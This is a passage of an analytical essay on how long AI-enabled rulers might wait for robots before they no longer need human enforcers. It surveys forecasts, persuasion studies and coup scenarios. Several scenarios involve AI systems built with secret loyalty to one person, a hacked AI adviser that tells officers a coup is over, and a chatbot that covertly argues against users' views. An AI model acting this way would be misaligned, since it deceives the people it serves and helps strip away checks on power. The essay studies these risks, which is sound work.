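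Waymo's recent record supports Lee's view of how long it takes to remove people completely. In July 2026, Brooks described a service in which customer agents deal with passengers' problems, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but in May it pulled back from freeways after several safety incidents.

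Remote helpers might be good enough for a ruler, though. If 10,000 police robots each make 1,000 decisions a day and get 99% right, about 100,000 decisions a day will go wrong unless a person steps in. At 99.99%, the number falls to 1,000, which one control room of loyal staff could handle.

That average is misleading because unusual situations tend to happen at the same time. On 4 July 2026, when people flocked to the Golden Gate Bridge to watch fireworks, Waymo's cars caused traffic jams that lasted for hours across the north side of San Francisco. A mass uprising would be far more unusual than a fireworks display, so police robots would probably need the most human help during one, just when a ruler most needed them to work without it.

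More practice would help, but most governments have few uprisings to learn from. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", expects future AI to need much less practice. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It sees no reason why AI could not come to learn as quickly as people, or faster. Nothing rules this out, but a teenager starts with years of experience of moving about in the world, and nobody has yet built a robot that learns as quickly.

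### Tacit knowledge

Skilled workers learn many things on the job that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to get the chip plants running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings a particular machine needs.

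Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that AI may become so good at learning that it can work out the missing parts by experiment. Lee agrees that companies will try. But he suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines, the work that depends most on experience.

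This is a serious obstacle to an economy without people, but a much smaller one for a ruler who can keep the engineers. It would matter more in setting up new robot factories and in police work. An experienced officer may sense that a crowd is about to turn violent, or know how hard to hold someone. AI could learn some of this from what police body cameras already record, although that footage, like Tesla's, doesn't capture touch.

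### Adoption at the speed of institutions

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI would change the world slowly even if the technical problems disappeared. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use the products. Each step has its own speed limit, so rapid progress in methods does not lead to equally rapid adoption.

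Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

They expect it to take longest where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because engineers could put more cars on the road only after showing that the existing ones were safe. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra separates two causes of such delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still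 makes mistakes.

A repressive government could shorten some of these delays by testing its robots on prisoners or protesters without their consent, but it would still have to wait for enough of the right situations to occur.

The AI Futures Project team replied that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. They cited a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. In the team's scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. But the team acknowledged that adoption faces more barriers when it involves building robots and refitting factories, which is most of what a robot force requires. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more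 than a couple of years once the abilities exist, partly because AI companies could buy or build the slower parts of their supply chain.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argued that AI could not remove bottlenecks in the outside world by improving its own design, so a new breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about slow adoption. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk in July, called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". That is a large exception, because many people who expect robots soon are predicting such a discontinuity.

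Military AI is another exception, and it matters more here. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out of their analysis. Scott Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that most of the brakes they describe are weak or missing in armed forces. His reasons are that armies fear falling behind an enemy, that other people suffer much of the harm from their mistakes, and that secrecy protects failures from scrutiny. The Pentagon's AI strategy directs officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and it puts at risk the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. In Ukraine, a government-backed programme lets foreign companies test weapons on the battlefield without waiting months for permits, as they would elsewhere.

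Sullivan shows convincingly that armies will field AI before it is ready, but his examples are mostly software and weapons for use against an enemy, such as the Israeli systems that raised the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. An army can spread targeting software as fast as it can install it, but a robot that makes arrests also needs a body, and fielding it early would not make its joints last longer. Many police forces also answer to courts and newspapers in their own country, so Sullivan's reasons apply best to armies and to police under a government that has silenced both.

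### Machines the ruler has to trust

A ruler of that kind could accept robots that were too expensive or unreliable for a business, and would not be sued if they injured a protester by mistake. Brooks thinks that outside events usually delay new technology, but he notes that bad enough ones sometimes speed it up. A government fighting for survival would have little reason to wait for better robots.

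But the robots could also injure the ruler's own people. Brooks warns in his essay on dexterity that nobody should come within three metres of a full-size walking robot. Most humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, and if one falls, its metal legs can swing hard enough to injure anyone nearby. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions is eight times as heavy and falls with at least eight times the energy. Several companies have turned to lighter robots, but these cannot carry much and would struggle to drag a person to a van. In the comments, a reader who seemed to work on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely work beside people in industry. Brooks doubted it would arrive that soon. In the meantime, a regime could use robots with wheels or four legs, or keep its officers well away from the humanoids.

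Armed robots also have to tell friends from enemies, and a ruler may be more cautious about their mistakes than any business would be. A ruler might accept some rate of error from robots facing a hostile crowd but would not tolerate the same rate from robots guarding the ruler's bedroom. The ruler would also struggle to find out what the error rate was. Sullivan argues that secrecy and pressure to report success make it hard for outsiders to judge military AI. The same pressures would distort what officials tell a dictator, and the generals who bought the robots would be especially reluctant to admit that they did not work.

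A ruler could respond by putting the machines on the streets first and keeping human guards at the palace. Those guards could not stop a crackdown elsewhere in the city by refusing orders, but they could still overthrow the ruler.

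## The view that power could be concentrated without waiting for robots

A ruler without robots may still be able to use AI to escape most checks on power. According to Forethought, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all with human enforcers. Some writers think AI that only does cognitive work could make such takeovers easier. If they are right, a small group might control a country years before machines could police it.

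In the AXRP interview, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to take power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, someone who already heads the state removes the checks on their power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. His clearest example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, though nobody can name the exact day it changed. Davidson thinks mature democracies resist military coups well but executive coups much less well, and he expects AI to make executive coups more likely.

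### An elected leader with better AI than the opposition

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new government agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for personal use. AI-designed messages win the ruling party landslide victories. The leader uses AI to monitor the population and to help choose which opponents to prosecute. The leader then uses AI to launch a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, nobody is strong enough to stop it.

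The most believable part of this scenario is the cheap labour. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax office that can audit only one company in a hundred has to choose its targets. With AI auditors, it could audit every newspaper and donor that supports the opposition, and it would probably find mistakes in most of their accounts. Each case might be legal. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson describes something similar in Hungary, where leaders sued or threatened critical media and gave them no government contracts. He compares the result to hundreds of paper cuts, none of them bad enough to rally people against the government.

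Brilliant political strategy is more speculative. Davidson expects AI to become good at it later than at coding, mathematics or persuasion, because developers cannot easily train for it. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is either right or wrong, a political plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure why. The podcast's host added that a leader might ignore good advice. Davidson agreed, but pointed out that democratic politicians can ignore their AI advisers too.

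Better strategy also helps much less if everyone has it. Judges, journalists and opposition parties with equally good AI could spot each move and prepare a response. Forethought expects a few actors to end up controlling the best AI, because training costs keep rising and governments may centralise development. Davidson calls it "basically unclear" whether even exclusive access would be enough for an executive coup. He thinks a leader would mostly use that access to get loyal AI systems installed in the government and the army.

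### What experiments on persuasion have found

The landslide victories in Forethought's scenario depend on AI being able to change how people vote. Researchers have tested AI persuasion many times, and the results look alarming only in experiments that are less like ordinary life.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, did paid research and could win up to £1,000.

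| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

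Five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had worn off. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, there was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which voters rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes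 by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

Election campaigns have run into the same problem of getting people to listen. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found little sign of this in the US midterm elections. When one campaign sent voters AI-written text messages, only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. That is weaker evidence, because many other things affect an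 election and AI was used here only to make advertisements.

A shift of one point could decide a close election if it reached every voter and changed votes as much as opinions, but it would not produce a landslide. These experiments do not rule out other ways of controlling what people believe. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which offers people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Faking a foreign attack is manipulation on a scale that no researcher could test. A government could also shut down the opposition's newspapers instead of trying to win arguments against them.

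### Officials who cannot refuse

Persuading voters matters less if a leader can replace the officials who would resist. Forethought worries about AI systems with singular loyalty, meaning that their makers built them to obey one person or small group above law and institutions. In one scenario, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch and must put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

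On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Davidson gives the example of DOGE, the cost-cutting body that tried to fire large numbers of US federal employees. It met resistance, and the government still needed people to do the work. If AI could do the work, a president could complete the layoffs, or set up new agencies run by AI and leave the old ones with nothing to do. Forethought is especially concerned about institutions meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions.

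Replacing officials with AI needs no robots, because most officials work at desks. AGI could by definition do their jobs, so the change would wait only for procurement, legal changes and political approval. Many official decisions also harm people without physical force. An AI official could freeze a bank account, cancel a passport or revoke a broadcaster's licence. Most people would feel the effects at once and have no human official to plead with.

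This view has two important limits. First, Davidson stresses that the danger rises sharply when AI fully replaces people, because a leader whose staff only use AI still needs the staff. If AI counts the votes but a person has to certify the result, that person can refuse. Second, some orders have to be enforced physically. An AI official can order an eviction, but if the tenant bars the door, somebody has to break it down. As long as that job falls to a police officer, the officer can refuse.

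### How a minority can win a military coup

A military coup depends even more directly on whether armed people obey. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers try to end up on the winning side. If so, more than one outcome can be stable. Soldiers may hate a government but obey it because each expects the others to arrest anyone who rebels. After a successful coup, the same soldiers may obey the plotters for the same reason.

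Some invented numbers show how little their own preferences need to matter. Suppose a soldier prefers the government, and values siding with it at 1 point. Ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, costs 10 points, because the losers may go to prison. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, the two choices are worth:

siding with the government: 1 − 10p

siding with the coup: −10(1 − p)

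The second is larger when p is above 0.55. A soldier with no preference would join whenever p is above 0.5, so the government's popularity raises the threshold by only five percentage points. The plotters can therefore concentrate on raising p without trying to change the soldier's opinion of the government.

They do this by announcing that they have won, which works only if soldiers believe it. According to Davidson, a claim that everyone in the country has always supported them would sound ridiculous, but seizing a few important buildings makes a more modest claim credible. If nobody contradicts it on the radio and no fighting breaks out, it seems true. Civilians then have little reason to resist a government that appears to control the whole army, and some coups succeed without anyone being killed.

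This is why a few battalions can be enough for a coup, but only while soldiers in the rest of the army are unsure what the others will do. Davidson concedes that if two-thirds of the army opposed the coup, and all of them knew the others did too, the remaining third would lose.

Davidson gives a starker example. His interviewer had suggested that a coup would be hard if military AI systems were as varied in their loyalties as people are. Davidson answered that 10% being secretly loyal to the plotter would be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The example assumes that the army has already automated much of its force, so it doesn't describe a coup without military AI. But human soldiers who stay in their barracks until they know who has won have the same effect as the inactive 90%.

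AI could help plotters keep a human army from resisting a coup. In another Forethought scenario, officers have come to rely on AI for strategic advice. Several companies offer it, but most officers use the same system because it is the best. A few senior officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into that system, which then tells all its users at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. The plotters occupy the main government buildings and meet no serious opposition. AI systems have become much better at hacking since Forethought wrote this, so the break-in now looks less far-fetched.

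A radio broadcast gives every listener the same message, and listeners know who controls the station. An AI adviser could answer each officer's doubts separately, and officers who had trusted it for years might not suspect anything. We can learn little from the persuasion experiments about how well this would work, because they measured opinions about policy, while here the officers only need to be wrong about one fact for a few hours.

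But they can check that fact in other ways. They can telephone a friend in another regiment or send someone to look at the parliament building. The government can also broadcast its own message, and if the president appears live on television, people will stop believing an adviser that says the government has fallen. Davidson also describes US military personnel as strongly loyal to the Constitution and confident that their colleagues are too. An American officer would so find it hard to believe that the whole army had joined a coup. The same message would be much more believable in a country that had had three coups in the past decade.

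### Fewer enforcers, under closer watch

A leader who has won power must still deal with people who resist it. AI could reduce the number of enforcers this takes, even if it can't do the physical work. One way is to arrest organisers before a protest starts. Detaining a thousand people at home takes far fewer police than stopping a crowd of hundreds of thousands.

How many enforcers this saves depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 who could organise a mass protest. If the government's AI identifies 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, its list will contain 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Arresting them all would take an enormous police operation and would probably provoke a mass protest.

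If the AI wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000, the list would shrink to about 1,900 names, nearly half of them organisers. With teams of four making two arrests each, 3,800 officers could get through the list in one night. Human secret police could never read the messages of 10 million people closely enough for this, but cheap AI analysts might. They could recheck everyone the first search flagged and discard most of the mistakes. The arrests would work less well against a movement that had no fixed leaders or could quickly replace its leaders.

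AI could also watch the enforcers. In an army of 100,000, one soldier in five might be willing to shoot at protesters. A typical unit of 100 would then have about 20 willing soldiers, who would see most of their comrades holding back. If AI could identify the willing soldiers, the ruler could move them into 200 units that would obey. The ruler would then have 20,000 reliable enforcers, even though the army as a whole would be no more loyal than before.

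Monitoring would also make it harder for the others to organise. Officers who oppose an order need to find out whether their colleagues agree, and each conversation is a risk. Many would not raise the subject at all if they assumed that AI was listening to everything. If Bangladesh's government had learned early enough of the junior officers' reported reluctance to shoot, it might have transferred them or kept their units out of the capital.

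Such a system might predict refusals badly, since many soldiers don't know what they will do until they receive the order. Soldiers would also learn to hide their views. And a warning that a colonel is disloyal is useless unless somebody will arrest the colonel. If AI reported that nearly the whole army was disloyal, the ruler would understand the danger better but might have nobody to make the arrests. Monitoring therefore helps most when a ruler already has a core of loyal enforcers and needs to know whom else to trust.

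### States that depend less on their citizens

Citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. Governments built schools when they needed educated workers and extended political rights when they needed motivated armies. Even tax collection relies mostly on people paying without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive.

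AI could weaken a government's dependence on its citizens year by year. Forethought compares the effect to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals. Their governments collect money from the resource instead of from taxpayers, and they tend to become less accountable. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less to lose if its citizens became poor or angry. If AI also did most office work, a strike by accountants or civil servants would cause little disruption.

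People who do physical work would keep their bargaining power for longer than office workers. If robots develop as slowly as Lee expects, lorry drivers and electricians could still bring a country to a halt decades after AI had replaced lawyers. A government would still depend on part of its population, though a smaller part. It would also still need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help security services prevent unrest, but until machines can use force, the government has to keep its human enforcers content.

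Citizens would also keep their votes, and as long as elections stayed fair, they could elect politicians who promised them a share of the AI companies' profits. The slow loss of economic influence is most dangerous when combined with an executive coup, because it removes the strikes and tax revolts that might otherwise stop a leader from rigging elections.

### Taking power and keeping it

All these routes leave the new ruler dependent on people who can change sides. Davidson says that in Ghana, officers who had seized power eventually handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. Even with guns, the officers needed other people to make the country work. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace many of those people. Replacing the soldiers would still require robots, so robots may matter more for keeping power than for taking it.

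That argument is a good reply to the claim that control of AI would by itself make a ruler impossible to overthrow. It gives much less reason to expect such a ruler to fall soon, because dictators have stayed in power for decades with human enforcers, and AI could help them choose those enforcers better and catch plots sooner.

A ruler who expects robots also has to survive only until they arrive. Suppose that takes eight years, and each year there is a 10% chance that enforcers will defect and bring the ruler down. The ruler then has a 43% chance of lasting long enough (0.9^8). If AI reduces the yearly risk to 3%, the chance rises to 78%. A longer lag gives enforcers more opportunities to defect, but AI that makes defection rarer can offset much of that effect.

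Forethought expects that a ruler could eventually replace even the most loyal supporters with AI, and the enforcers might foresee this. A general who helps the ruler through those eight years may be helping to make generals unnecessary, so the best time to defect would be before the robots arrive. But a general who defects first and finds that nobody follows will probably go to prison, so each may still wait for another to begin.

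## What published estimates say about the lag

The eight-year wait in that example is invented. Published estimates imply lags ranging from negative, meaning the robots come before the AI, to several decades. These estimates differ in what they measure. Some lags are measured from AGI and others from today, and some end with a working robot while others end with an economy that needs no people. None of the estimates below is a forecast of how long after AGI machines could replace police officers, so all of them need adjusting before they can be used to estimate that lag.

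### Surveys of researchers and economists

The longest estimate of the lag comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about two milestones. The first is when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

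| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, yet the occupation milestone should come no later than the task milestone. A plumber's occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do the plumber's job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap either, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. Different respondents answered the two questions, and perhaps those asked about "occupations" pictured the whole job of a surgeon or plumber, while those asked about "tasks" pictured something smaller.

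The gap is also unstable. In the previous year's survey, the 50% dates were 2060 and 2164, or 104 years apart. The gap then shrank by 35 years in one year, which is unlikely for a real forecast about robots. Even the first milestone comes later than AGI, since "every task" includes physical ones. The survey is therefore poor evidence about the lag, though it strongly suggests that researchers' answers about automation are inconsistent.

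The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI matches highly competent chief executives. In this scenario, robots can find their way around any home, work faster and more reliably than people, and do every task in autonomous factories. On average, economists gave a 14% chance that this scenario would be the closest match to reality in 2030.

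That answer doesn't separate doubts about robots from doubts about AI, because the scenario has both arriving by the same date. The economists' growth forecasts are more informative. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth of about 3.5% a year, compared with 2.5% otherwise, which would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. An economy growing at 3.5% takes twenty years to double, whereas Binder calculates that a fully automated one could double its physical output in about one year. Physical output is not the same as GDP, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The economists must expect capable robots to spread slowly, or something else to hold the economy back.

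Other groups share the economists' caution. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also covers employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, and the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5%.

Epoch AI released a series of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026, alongside its production estimates. Answers to such questions aren't enough to estimate the lag, because they don't include when the forecaster expects AGI. Someone who expects a million capable robots in 2035 might expect AGI in 2028 or in 2050. It would be better to ask forecasters how many robots there will be five years after AGI, whenever that comes.

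### The robot build-out in "AI 2040"

The most detailed recent robot figures come from "AI 2040: Plan A". The AI Futures Project wrote that scenario as a recommendation, so the figures describe a world in which governments have deliberately slowed things down.

Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a blog post that largely endorses the plan, quotes its main numbers. Under the plan, participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and let robot and chip production grow at most fourfold each year. In 2032, the United States caps robots at 80 million, or about one for every two American workers. Demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000, more than six times the $30,000 that Binder assumes for the robot itself.

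The price of the permits shows that the limit is political. The AI Futures Project evidently thinks industry could build far more than 80 million robots by 2032 if governments let it. Even the capped figure is ambitious. At fourfold annual growth, it implies 20 million robots in 2031, 5 million in 2030 and a little over a million in 2029, only three years away.

In this scenario, the 80 million robots are at work three years before AI matches top human experts at nearly all tasks, around 2035. Governments then almost stop further AI progress. Slowing AI more than robotics gives robotics time to catch up. AGI in the weaker sense, AI that can do ordinary office work at a competitive cost, would arrive before 2035, so the lag might still be positive, but it would be short.

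In the scenario described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, and the economy roughly doubles every year. Robots must have taken over most physical work by then, within a few years of AI taking over most office work.

It is hard to tell how reliable these figures are. *A short summary of AI 2040* calls the plan excellent but says the AI Futures Project should have explained its robotics forecasts in more detail. Bayesian Investor finds the growth rates too high, and expects 30 to 60% a year under weaker restrictions, compared with a little over 80% in the scenario. Yet the same blogger expects robots to spread faster than in the scenario, with a large shock to employment by about 2031 if governments do not intervene. He or she also thinks permits would cost more than $200,000.

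In a reaction quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Timothy B. Lee writes that the plan seems so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. He blames an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people who, like him, do not. On his account, better hardware estimates, such as more accurate gearbox counts, would not reconcile the two sides.

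A ruler could not simply turn the scenario's robots into a police force. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that all the participating countries would closely monitor the special economic zones, partly to keep any of them from gaining an overwhelming advantage. Foreign inspectors would probably notice if a million robots left the zones for the capital. But because the robots would already exist, a ruler willing to break the agreement would not have to wait for factories to build them.

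### Forecasts by military officials

At an Axios event in July 2024, Mark Milley, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the US armed forces, was asked to look ten to fifteen years ahead. He said "my guess is a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic (Ceder, *One third of US military could be robotic by 2039*, 2024). The original report, Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024), adds that he expected the number of human troops to fall and other countries to redesign their forces similarly. While still chairman, he had made a vaguer forecast that robots would play a huge role within the next decade or so (South China Morning Post, *Top US general predicts much of world’s armies, navies and air forces*).

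Milley did not assume AGI when he forecast a date between 2034 and 2039. He expected AI systems to command some of the robots, but he based his forecast on trends that were already under way. Calculating a lag therefore requires an AGI date from another source, and the result depends on which date is used. If AGI arrives in 2028, the robots follow six to eleven years later. If it arrives in 2050, the median date in the spring 2026 expert survey, the robots come eleven to sixteen years before it.

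Milley also left "robotic" undefined. Axios reports that the services were working on projects such as aircraft that fly alongside human pilots, uncrewed boats and submarines, and army units that mix soldiers with machines. Other robots might carry supplies or wounded soldiers. If he was counting vehicles, a third of the force could be robotic while the army employed almost as many people as before.

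A ruler who had replaced a third of the soldiers with robots would still need most of the human soldiers to obey. But a third could be more than enough for a coup. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the military succeeded because the rest stood aside. The robots would also have to be able to occupy buildings such as a parliament, which submarines cannot do.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, assumes that AGI will arrive in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He doubles the longest AGI timeline given by the heads of AI companies and still gets AGI by 2035. He expects that at some point after 2030, AI will completely control the opening battles of a war, and any country that keeps people in the decision loop will lose. Building the machines for this would not require an industrial explosion, since Ukraine already makes eight million drones a year with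 an economy that Lacey puts at 1/125 the size of America's.

In Lacey's forecast, the lag for these opening battles is close to zero. But he thinks that the loser may refuse to give up, and that both sides will then run out of drones and missiles. Soldiers would have to go in and hold the ground, as the Roman legions did. He bases this on past wars and the chance that AGI will fail in situations outside its training, and he does not examine what future ground robots might be able to do. He also gives no date at which machines could hold ground. That is the part of his forecast that matters most for human enforcers, because controlling a city is much more like holding ground than like a drone strike.

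### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Starting event | End event | Implied lag | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027" (2025) | AGI announced, July 2027 | Machines could overpower people, late 2029 | A little over 2 years | Superintelligence directs the build-out |
| Forethought (2025) | Start of the intelligence explosion | Fully autonomous robot factories | No total given | AI directs human workers, then robots |
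| Binder (August 2026) | AGI | Robot production in the tens of millions | A few years | AI supplies labour but no new technology |
| "AI 2040" (July 2026) | AI matches top experts, about 2035 | 80 million US robots, 2032 | Less than zero | Large, but governments limit it |
| Cotra (2026) | 2026 | AI can sustain itself without people | Probably under 10 years | AI becomes much more intelligent and automates physical work |
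| Lee (2026) | 2026 | AI can sustain itself without people | Median of 50 years | Smarter AI removes few physical obstacles |
| Grace and colleagues (survey of October 2023) | Machines beat people at every task | Machines could do every occupation | 69 years between the 50% dates | Not specified |
| Milley (July 2024) | 2024 | A quarter to a third of US forces robotic | 10 to 15 years | AI may command robots; no AGI |
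| Lacey (August 2026) | AGI | AI controls the opening battles | Close to zero | AI plans and fights without people |

Only some of these estimates start from AGI. Cotra's and Lee's do not, but Lee made another estimate in the same debate that more directly addresses the lag. He can imagine an AI that makes all the high-level decisions for a whole society, while people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work it assigns them. He thinks this would be possible "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

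An AI of that kind would be at least an AGI, so Lee's view implies a lag of at least ten years for the full range of human work. That minimum is compatible with his fifty-year median, but it also allows for a much shorter wait. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would use the same power to refuse that enforcers have.

Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for forecasting economic growth over the century, but in a country whose ruler has just gained control of an AGI, those few years may be the only time left in which soldiers can refuse orders.

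### How much depends on the end point

Cotra expects milestones weaker than full self-sufficiency to be more useful to policymakers. To see how much the choice of end point matters, suppose a robot good enough for police work is ready for mass production and factories make 50,000 in the first year. The table gives the year in which the total passes each end point if annual output then doubles every year or quadruples, as "AI 2040" allows.

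| Total robots built | Output doubles every year | Output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000, a large police force | Year 3 | Year 2 |
| 1 million | Year 5 | Year 3 |
| 100 million, the low end of Lee's range for replacing human workers | Year 11 | Year 7 |

With output doubling, the lag ranges from three years to eleven, and the rows differ only in the number of robots required. Two forecasters who agree completely about robot production could therefore publish figures eight years apart. The growth rate matters much less for a police force than for a whole economy. Quadrupling output instead of doubling it cuts four years from the time needed to reach 100 million robots, but only one year from the time needed to reach 200,000.

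The calculation starts once a suitable robot exists, so it leaves out most of the software and hardware stages, as well as fielding. The length of those stages depends on what the robot has to do, and policing may be harder than factory or warehouse work. A country could have 80 million factory and warehouse robots and still have none that could safely bring a struggling suspect down a flight of stairs. Estimates based on the whole economy probably overstate how long a ruler would wait for enough robots, but they may understate the wait for robots with the right abilities.

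## Whether simulation could teach robots quickly

How long a ruler would wait for robots with the right abilities depends partly on how fast robots can learn. A robot that practises on real objects gains one hour of experience per hour, breaks things, and needs someone to reset the scene after each attempt. In a simulation, thousands of virtual copies can practise at once without breaking anything. Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control software in simulation and then running it on a real robot. If this worked for every skill, an AGI could finish most of the software stage of the lag inside a data centre. So far it works very well for walking but much less well for skills that use the hands.

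### From a virtual robot to a real one

Engineers call the control software a policy. It takes in sensor readings and sends out motor commands, often dozens of times a second. They usually train it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. For a four-legged robot, they would do roughly the following:

1. Describe the robot in software, including the mass of each part, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor, and add a scene such as a staircase.
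2. Run thousands of copies in parallel, each from a slightly different starting position.
3. Score every copy, with points for moving forward and deductions for falling. The training program makes high-scoring movements more likely, and the copies try again.
4. Vary the physics between attempts, because nobody knows the exact values for the real robot. One copy may walk on ice while another has a weak knee motor.
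5. Load the policy onto a real robot and see what goes wrong.
6. Use recordings of the failures to correct the simulator or the policy, then repeat.

Varying the physics is known as domain randomisation. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives its objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

π* = arg max over π of E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [ E [ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] ]

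Here ξ is one set of physical values, such as masses and friction, and p(ξ) is the distribution from which the simulator draws a new set for each attempt. The reward for taking action a_t in state s_t is r(s_t, a_t). The sum adds up the rewards over one attempt, with later rewards counting slightly less because γ is usually just below one. The inner E averages over chance events for a fixed ξ, and the outer E averages over the possible values of ξ. The best policy, π*, has the highest overall average.

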